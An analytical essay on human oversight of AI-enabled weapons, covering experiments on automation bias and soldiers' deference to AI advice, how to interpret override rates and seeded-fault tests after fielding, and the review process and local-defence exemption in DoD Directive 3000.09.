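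I would be cautious about relying on the curve, though, because it counts every switch, including some to the right answer. Only 25 respondents got both knowledge questions right, so its upper end is based on few people. The average respondent also identified 2.65 of 5 practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their first answer.

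### Cadets and the "tested" label

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent.

Those percentages understate how common the error was, because they are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The estimated error rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, so the cadets still made the error less than half as often.

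Military education may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their comparison cannot establish this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, by which time AI tools had become common. They were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The regression controls for practice scores, but not for other ways in which people who get into West Point differ from the civilians.

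Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The advice was equally unreliable under both labels. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-placed confidence, and outside the laboratory a record of testing is usually some evidence of reliability. The result matters for fielding because a weapon gains the better label when it passes its final review. Operators may then start to defer to it more, before they have seen how it behaves in their own hands.

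In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no detectable deference among 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger walked into view carrying a rifle or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software would draw, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. A study of 81 people could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the two-thirds that Holbrook found.

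The most likely reason for the gap is that participants differed in how well they could check for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a memory, the aircraft spotters had a partial view, and the Australian gunners could see the stranger's hands. This explanation fits all the experiments, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. It also suggests a problem for air defence, because a radar operator cannot look at the aircraft. The operator is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants than to that of the gunners, seeing a track on a screen that is often produced by the same computer that labelled it, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

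### False alarms and refusals

Overrides can also become more frequent with use if missiles make up a smaller share of what the radar tracks than they did in trials. Suppose the battery's software recognises 99 percent of missiles and mislabels one in every 1,000 harmless aircraft as a missile. In a trial with 50 missiles and 50 harmless aircraft, practically every alarm is real. If the radar then tracks 10,000 harmless aircraft and one missile in a year of service, the same software raises about ten false alarms for every real one.

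Operators learn from false alarms. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. A crew that did this with the battery would act on roughly one alarm in eleven. About nine of its ten overrides would be correct, but it would probably ignore the missile. Its override rate would be far higher than in the trial, although the software had not changed.

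Crews may even mute the alarm or switch the system off, which researchers call disuse. The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system were seriously concerned about false activations because they could lead pilots to do this.

People can also distrust software they have never seen fail. The largest recent study with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference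 was largest when many civilians stood to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This study is better evidence about soldiers than any study of students, and it should lower confidence in the common assumption that a person who approves AI-generated targets will rubber-stamp them. It is less informative about what happens after fielding. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Survey participants have not seen the long run of correct recommendations that complacency requires, so the findings apply best to a crew's first days with a new system. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

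The comparison between human and AI sources also cannot show whether the extra refusals were right. The human check is meant to stop strikes that would kill civilians on bad information, but refusal can also be an error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

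Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, which makes their figures on refusal harder to use. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the 516 cadet trials they analyse are about as many as one would expect if they kept every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who had been right the first time and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

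### Do trained crews behave like students?

Experience does not always stop operators from relying on failing software. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to software. Only 35 percent of students used it under normal conditions and 50 percent when they were busy, but its failures did not deter those who did. In Riley's follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the software the whole time it was failing.

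*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional airline pilots in a simulator whose automation was set to fail in ways that the instruments revealed. The pilots missed about half of the failures. Because they were experienced and doing a version of their own job, their results carry over to military crews better than those of students working with a marker and a fuel gauge.

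Gawron summarises a study of 143 incidents on real flights from 1986 to 1992, in which the main problem was that pilots had failed to monitor something. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less common category. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which people with no other task monitored well. It also suggests that an army that wants operators to keep checking should look at their workload before warning them about trusting automation too much.

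Individuals also differ considerably in how well they monitor automation. In another experiment that Gawron reviews, 40 students filled in a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency, then monitored an automated system in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored above the median monitored less well and tended to score higher on proneness to boredom. A trial with a hand-picked crew may leave out the people who monitor worst when little is happening, although an ordinary unit will include several of them.

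Surveys of what officers think of AI are a poor substitute for this kind of test. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used an experimental survey to study what shapes US officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The results can help predict which systems officers will welcome, but an officer who is wary of AI in a questionnaire can still approve a recommendation without reading it after handling dozens of others in the same shift.

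None of these experiments followed a crew through months of routine service, so the part of the prediction that matters most after fielding rests on sessions of an hour or two. The predicted direction is well supported, at least for busy operators using software that performs consistently, but it would be irresponsible to use the 33 percent figure from 1993 in a safety case for a missile battery.

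### Remedies with measured effects

Exposing operators to failures during training is one of the best-supported ways to keep them checking. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw occasional wrong diagnoses during training later looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify the software's advice than those who had only seen it work, though they still did not check everything they should have. Simply telling trainees that software can fail is much less effective. People followed Holbrook's robot even after it told them it could make mistakes.

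Giving the job back to the operator for a while also improves monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 study. After 40 minutes of poor monitoring, some participants watched the engine gauges themselves for 10 minutes before the automation was turned back on. They then detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. A battery crew could do something similar by classifying tracks by hand in a simulator at the start of each shift, which would also help against loss of skill. The experimental sessions were too short to show whether the benefit lasts for a whole shift.

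Varying the software's reliability had the largest effect in the 1993 study, but commanders will not make a working missile battery less reliable to keep its crew alert. They could instead vary the software's reliability in simulators or plant faults in drills, which would also measure how many faults the crew catches. Too many faults may teach crews to refuse sound proposals, for example if the software is wrong in a fifth of the drills and almost never in service.

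Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were accountable for something else or not at all. Imposing accountability on the airline pilots in 1998 made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more, whatever the experimenters had told them. Professional crews know that they will have to answer for an accident, so another reminder probably adds little. It may matter more what they are accountable for, since a crew may expect blame for a missile that gets through but not for a wrong approval.

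Changes to the interface are the least settled remedy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators think before they see the software's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in software for planning healthy meals. But their own participants had chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before receiving the robot's advice, and most still gave way when the advice differed from their answer. Answering first protects operators only if they have evidence they can recheck.

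Explanations can reduce misplaced trust in software or increase it. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the intelligence made personnel as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by human officers, which is an improvement only if the strikes were sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs made users verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For the battery, this suggests it would be better to show the operator the track's raw speed, height and route from a second radar than a sentence explaining why the software classified it as a missile.

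## How to read a falling override rate

Suppose a battery's crew overrode 12.5 percent of the software's proposals in trials and overrides 6.5 percent after a year in service. The software may have improved, or the crew may have stopped checking its proposals. A commander would keep the battery running in the first case and retrain the crew in the second, but cannot tell from the override rate alone which has happened.

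### Three unknowns and one number

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong decisions that the operator overrides, and *f* the share of right decisions that the operator overrides. Then:

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

missed-error rate = e·(1 − h)

In the first formula, e·h covers the overrides that corrected an error, and (1 − e)·f covers those that blocked a sound proposal. A good operator has a high *h* and a low *f*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, calls this appropriate reliance, meaning people intervene when the output is wrong and trust the system when it works well.

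The table applies the formulas to 1,000 proposals, using invented figures.

| | Trials | Service, better software | Service, less watchful crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (*e*) | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of wrong proposals the crew overrides (*h*) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of right proposals the crew overrides (*f*) | 5% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Correct overrides | 80 | 16 | 40 |
| Mistaken overrides | 45 | 49 | 25 |
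| Override rate | 12.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Missed errors | 20 (2%) | 4 (0.4%) | 60 (6%) |

Although both crews have the same override rate, the less watchful crew misses 15 times as many errors as the crew with better software. It also blocks fewer sound proposals than it did in trials, because people who check less find fewer reasons to object.

Checking which overrides were right can mislead a reviewer who doesn't also count the errors operators missed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spent, and warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. In this example, a reviewer who looked only at overrides might praise the less watchful crew, which missed 60 errors, and retrain the crew with better software, which missed 4. The less watchful crew was right in 40 of its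 65 overrides, or 62 percent, almost the same as the 64 percent in trials. The crew with better software was right in only 16 of 65, or 25 percent, because even a careful operator's objections are mostly mistaken when the software is rarely wrong.

The review also does not separate *e* from *h*. Forty correct overrides could mean that the software made 100 errors and the crew caught 40 percent of them, or that it made 50 and the crew caught 80 percent.

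One way to tell whether the software has improved or the crew has become less watchful is to audit proposals that nobody overrode. Each crew in the example let 935 proposals through. A random sample of 100 of these would contain no errors about two times in three if the software had improved, but only about once in a thousand if the crew had become less watchful. The audit works only if someone can establish afterwards what each object was. That is easy for an airliner that landed on schedule, but it may be impossible for an object an interceptor destroyed over the sea.

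### Seeded faults

The other way is to measure *h* directly by planting errors on purpose (seeded faults), as the laboratory studies did. The share of planted errors that operators catch is an estimate of *h*, regardless of how often the software errs on its own.

Suppose the crew caught 24 of 30 seeded faults in trials and catches 12 of 30 similar ones after a year in service. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the catch rate are about 61 to 92 percent in trials and 23 to 59 percent in service. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If the crew had caught 24 again, better software would be the more likely reason for the lower override rate.

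The unit can also use *h* to estimate its missed errors, by multiplying the number of correct overrides by (1 − h)/h. For the less watchful crew, that gives 40 × 0.6/0.4, or 60 per 1,000 proposals, with a plausible range of about 27 to 136 from the uncertainty in *h* alone. For the crew with better software, the range is about 1 to 10. Thirty faults therefore give only a rough estimate, but they are enough to tell these two situations apart. They are too few to reliably detect a decline in *h* from 80 to 70 percent, which would take about 300 faults in each period for a four-in-five chance.

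Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principles of seeding faults to before airport screening, the best-known use, and quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar. Many airports now project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these projected threats, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that seeded faults can measure how well people detect real ones, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31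 in one data set and none in another.

About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula that fitted their data, 30 threats would give a reliability of only about 0.4, and reaching 0.8 would take about 170. If the same figures apply to weapon crews, a battery could use 30 seeded faults to judge its crew as a whole but not to decide which member needs retraining. The faults also have to be hard enough. The figure of 100 held only where screeners missed more than a tenth of the threats on average, because a test that everybody passes doesn't show which operators are better.

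The airport planted threats in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a battery would need about 1,000 real proposals to fit in 30 seeded faults, which could take years in a quiet sector.

Operators may also expect the test. The screeners knew that the planted threats measured their performance, and the machine showed them immediately whether they had found one. People are more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, and airports plant threats partly to counteract this. A crew that regularly encounters seeded faults will therefore probably check more carefully than one that never does. This improves safety, but the measured *h* is probably too high for a crew without such tests. Trials and service also need similar seeding rates to be comparable.

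Some tests are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray but only 8 percent when it placed the threat in a bag, so careful placement helps a lot. On a radar screen, a false track that appears out of nowhere and flies perfectly straight might be just as obvious as the gun. Operators who learn to spot the fakes will score well but may still miss real errors. Testers can also plant only the faults they think of, and an enemy may produce others.

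Faults cannot be seeded safely in live weapons, because any fault the crew misses ends in a real launch. Disconnecting the launchers solves that problem but leaves the airfield undefended during the drill. Units therefore have to use simulators, or real consoles taken out of the defence for an hour. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, similarly requires test strategies to include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. It also requires testers to combine live equipment with simulation so that they can explore failures safely.

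A crew in a simulator knows that nobody will die, so its score may differ from its performance on duty. The change between two simulator scores is easier to trust than either score alone, as long as the drills are equally realistic and the crew has not learned to recognise the simulated faults.

### When a trial finds no errors

If a system's true error rate is *p* and its decisions are independent, the chance that *n* decisions in a row contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n. The statistician James Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons. A surgeon with no deaths in *n* operations can be 95 percent confident that the risk of death is at most about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence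 levels. The 3 becomes about 2.3 at 90 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99 percent.

A battery that makes 200 proposals in a trial without an error could therefore still be wrong 1.5 percent of the time. At 2,000 proposals a year in service, that would be 30 wrong ones. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 proposals without an error. The rule applies to operators too. A crew that catches all 30 seeded faults could still be missing almost 10 percent of such faults.

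The rule assumes that the proposals are independent, but in military trials they often are not fully independent. If 200 proposals come from 10 flights by the same two aircraft over the same range, the proposals from one flight may all be right or wrong together. In the worst case, the trial contains only 10 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1.5 percent to about 26 percent.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. Thoroughness is especially important in a trial, because a report of "no missed errors" is informative only if someone independently checked the proposals the crew let through.

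The upper limit is not a best estimate either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old battery has a well-established error rate of 1 percent and a new one has made no errors in 200 proposals. A planner who compares 1 percent with the new battery's limit of 1.5 percent will keep the old one, even though the new one may well be better. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the trial results with everything else known, such as the record of a similar system. For a weapon, the developer should not decide alone which systems count as similar.

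Short trials are even less informative about how operators handle rare failures. If the software errs once in 1,000 proposals, a trial of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no error for the operator to catch. If one error occurs and the operator catches it, the 95 percent interval for *h* still runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that many high-consequence failures occur very rarely and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, so it recommends that testing continue after fielding.

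### What to log after fielding

A unit needs a record of every proposal, including those that nobody overrode, because it can't calculate the override rate or conduct an audit without them. Each entry should include the control mode, the software version, what was on the screen, the operator's response and how long it took. The guidebook recommends data logging, telemetry and user feedback for fielded systems, which could supply most of this information.

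Operators' answer times are an early warning that is easy to collect. If the typical approval time falls from 12 seconds to 2, the crew may have stopped reading the track, though they may also have become quicker with practice. The manual lists response time and workload among its measures, but defines them as how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle, so a programme could report both without timing any operator. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, and the guidebook suggests response time as a measure of how people and machines work together.

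The log should include the operator's reason for each override and a later verdict from someone who did not take part. The same reviewer should judge a random sample of accepted proposals, preferably without knowing what the crew decided. Reviewers must be able to answer "unknown", or they will tend to give the crew the benefit of the doubt.

The guidebook recommends plotting incorrect decisions, loss of control and major and minor failures over time. A unit should separate the incorrect decisions that operators caught from those they missed, because nobody can tell from the combined count whether operators are still checking. The guidebook also cautions that most models for such curves do not account for changes in the environment, which is a serious weakness when a system has just moved from a test range to a war. The unit should therefore also log the hours on duty, number of tracks, other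 tasks and rules of engagement for each shift.

The same record should include results from seeded faults, the difficulty of each fault, and whether the crew knew a test was coming. The closest official requirement is in the manual, which tells testers to evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" but sets no minimum share of those behaviors that users must catch. The guidebook says that evaluating human-machine teams takes more than questionnaires, and for supervised systems it recommends testing how well people respond to alerts. Such tests would not cover the battery's worst error, a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile with high confidence, because the software raises no alert when it makes that mistake. The guidebook's section on human performance standards mostly treats human skill as a benchmark for the machine, and the tools for it were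 still in development in September 2025.

The manual also requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. One criterion could be that a crew catches fewer than 18 of 30 seeded faults in a drill. A crew that still catches 80 percent of faults on average would meet that criterion in about one drill in 300, while a crew that has dropped to 40 percent would meet it in about 98 drills in 100.

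## The Pentagon's review before fielding

Suppose a battery's crew catches 80 percent of seeded faults in trials and 40 percent after a year in service. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) determines whether anyone in the Pentagon then has to look at the weapon again. It requires testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials, a process called senior review. Most air defence systems don't need senior review, although their operators often have the least time to override anything.

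### What the directive covers

The directive applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design through testing to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover the Army's Leader-Follower trucks as long as they are unarmed.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which makes it harder to classify software that proposes targets. Tan finds it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, a targeting program might need senior review even when an ordinary aircraft dropped the bomb.

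### Tests for every covered weapon

The testing rules apply no matter how a service buys the weapon. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet the specification (verification) and do the intended job (validation). Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour the designers did not anticipate.

For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This makes sense if an enemy keeps changing its decoys, but each update makes the override rate from the original trial a worse guide to the weapon crews now operate.

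The directive has no numerical pass mark. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for "the performance of autonomy". Nobody has a matching duty to set thresholds for operators, so a weapon's software could have to meet a reliability standard without any requirement for how often the crew catches its errors.

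### Who approves, and what they check

The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second unanimous approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

Formal development starts fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. A service can therefore experiment with an early prototype before any of these officials has approved it, though it cannot use it in combat.

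In the first review, the officials mostly examine the design. They verify that the system is designed to allow for human judgement, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and stop or request operator input when it cannot complete an engagement as intended. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the officials look more closely at the people who will use the weapon. Besides the demonstration of human judgement described earlier, they verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it, and that trained operators can easily understand the interface. They also check that the legal review is complete and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

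The directive does not specify how much evidence a demonstration requires, so the strength of the review depends heavily on who conducts it. A diligent reviewer could use these criteria to demand results from tests with deliberately planted faults, run with an ordinary crew at the end of a long shift. A programme might try to satisfy the same criteria with a clearly labelled veto button, a training course and one successful demonstration by fresh operators.

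A working group supports the three officials. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational testing offices and from the Joint Staff, and must be government employees or serving members of the military. The group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or defence agency asks. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who oversees training policy, has no representative in the group, which is odd because the final approval depends partly on training.

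### The exemption for local defence

The table applies the directive's exemptions to some invented weapons, assuming that none has a previous approval or a waiver.

| Weapon and use | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Missile battery that has only an approval mode | No |
| Battery in veto mode, defending a staffed airfield against incoming missiles | No |
| Gun in veto mode, defending a deployed uncrewed ship against drones | No |
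| Unsupervised jammer that disrupts drones' radio links without physical force | No |
| Battery defending the airfield with nobody supervising | Yes |
| Gun in veto mode that selects people as targets | Yes |
| Armed drones in veto mode that search for enemy missile launchers | Yes |

The airfield battery from earlier sections is exempt in veto mode because an operator supervises it, its targets are equipment and not people, and it protects a staffed installation from attacks that are either urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. A piloted aircraft presumably counts as equipment, so the exemption would still cover a battery that might mistake an airliner for a missile.

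The limits of "local defense" are less clear because the directive does not define the phrase. A battery beside a runway plainly qualifies, but one that covers a whole city or a long stretch of the front might not. Somebody in the service has to decide, and has an incentive to choose the reading that avoids another review.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. These weapons fire at threats that are already approaching, and people inside the defended area may die if the response is slow. The Navy has used close-in guns of this kind for decades. A long approval process for every new version could leave a base without protection it urgently needs.

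But urgent and massed attacks are also when an operator is least able to check what the software is doing. The exemption depends on an operator supervising the weapon, yet it skips the senior review in which top officials would examine whether that supervision works. It therefore assumes that the supervision works, which is what most needs testing.

The exemption has also grown. In the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, it covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 revision added the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as well as networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the site it protects. An operator in such a network may be far from both the launcher and the protected site, with only the network's data to check targets against.

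The 2023 text also omits a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets by themselves if communications fail. Its definition still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has selected, but this describes only what the weapon is "intended" to do, which is a weaker protection than an explicit design rule for lost communications.

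Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review, and the services must certify that operators have been trained. Acquisition rules must also require a written determination that the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An inspector could start with those determinations to learn why a particular battery had skipped senior review, although the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

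### What triggers a new review

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially and the change puts the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The more narrowly that approval is worded, the more often modifications could require a new review.

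Wood and Hamilton (2026) write in *Winning by the Rules* that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do, a point they call now familiar. If an enemy introduces new decoys every month, a strict reading of the countermeasures trigger would keep a weapon under almost permanent review, while a loose reading would let the weapon face threats its testers never considered.

Control mode is not one of the five triggers. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval as a whole unless it is exempt. An approval that covers both modes would let a commander switch between them. The airfield battery's approval mode is exempt because it is semi-autonomous, and its veto mode is exempt because it is for local defence, so the commander can remove the approval step without senior review.

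The directive does constrain that decision in another way, by requiring commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing, operator training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. An order to use veto mode would be hard to reconcile with that requirement if testers had tried the battery only in approval mode, but much easier if they had tried both modes, even briefly.

But leaving the battery unsupervised takes it outside the exemption, and the directive requires commanders to ensure that nobody leaves an exempt weapon unsupervised without specific approval. The rule works if the commander recognises that supervision has ended. It is harder to apply when an operator is formally on duty but has four batteries to watch, or hasn't looked at the screen for ten minutes.

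A change in the crew's behaviour does not trigger a new review either. In the example at the start of this section, the crew's catch rate halved while the algorithms, mission, environment, targets and countermeasures stayed the same, so the weapon is still the one the Pentagon approved.

New software can require further tests without requiring senior review. After initial operational testing, engineers must check that updates have not degraded critical safety features and look for new "operating states". The director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new state, and may require a full retest if an update changes how the system moves between states. An update that let the battery switch itself from approval to veto mode during a heavy raid should prompt this kind of review. A verbal order to change the mode by hand would not, because it leaves the software unchanged.

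### What the Pentagon must track after fielding

The directive does not require anyone to track override rates. The word "override" appears only in its definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that operators can override.

The Pentagon could still collect these figures under the existing rules. The director of operational testing sets standards for gathering data after fielding, and programmes must collect system data as the director instructs. The director could therefore require programmes to keep the kind of log described earlier.

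The directive requires all covered weapons to be monitored for changes in system design or operating environment that call for more testing. Weapons that go through senior review also need monitoring that catches changes in data inputs and "use". The directive does not define "use", but the word arguably covers a crew that has stopped checking. Most air defence missile batteries are exempt from senior review, so the wording most likely to cover a complacent crew does not apply to them.

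The 2023 revision improved on the 2012 list of checks before fielding, which did not include a monitoring regime. How well the revision works depends on the testing office's resources. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would probably struggle to examine operator logs from weapons already in service.

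### Waivers for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". An under secretary involved in the review or the Vice Chairman must request the waiver. It covers the approvals and the list of checks required for them, but not the directive's separate section on testing.

The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. The services still have their own duty to review each weapon's legality, so a waiver does not make an unlawful weapon lawful. But it may remove the step at which the three senior officials confirm that the legal review is complete.

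The main drawback of a waiver for the human check is that senior reviewers lose a chance to ask about operators. A weapon rushed to a war is likely to have had short trials and hurried training, and a reviewer might have questioned both. But soldiers may be dying for lack of the weapon, and a crew that catches only some of its errors could still be better than no defence. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver, so one granted in an emergency could stay in force after the emergency ends.

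### What the public record shows

In 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers.

The exemptions make the first explanation quite plausible, because batteries and ships' guns qualified as local defence, and a drone whose operator chose each target counted as semi-autonomous. But the process had handled no cases by 2019, so it was still unknown whether it would stop a bad system or whether its reviewers would notice weak evidence about operators.

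The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, published with the revised directive, described a commitment to "being a transparent global leader in establishing responsible policies". Eight months later, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department may have good reasons, since confirming a review would reveal that a weapon exists and roughly how autonomous it is. Outsiders therefore cannot see how officials apply the published rules.

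A search found no later count of senior reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Tan knows of no reports that the military has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but says the Pentagon has never directly ruled it out.

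Defenders of the process can point out that three senior officials have to agree twice, on top of the ordinary acquisition procedures. The spokesperson who declined to discuss cases said the directive ensures that the department fields such weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article, presented the revision as keeping the core of the policy while updating it for new technology and a changed security environment.

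Human Rights Watch agrees that the 2023 revision was not a radical change, but faults it for keeping significant loopholes from 2012. Its main example is the waiver. The local defence exemption seems to me the bigger gap for anyone concerned with overrides, because it applies to a whole class of weapons even when there is no emergency.

Some evidence also suggests that Pentagon programmes do not always follow written policy on AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely, and the projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets. Those guidelines are separate from senior review, so this does not show that anyone evaded the directive,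 but it is a reason to look for test results and operator logs before assuming that a programme has followed all its rules.

### What Congress is told

Congress receives more information than the public under three recent defence authorisation acts, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. The fiscal year 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029. The 2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

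According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a waiver notice must arrive within 30 days and include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice may have a classified annex. Because of the 30-day window, Congress could learn of a waiver after the weapon has been in combat for several weeks. But the committees can use the expected duration to decide when to ask whether the urgent need still exists.

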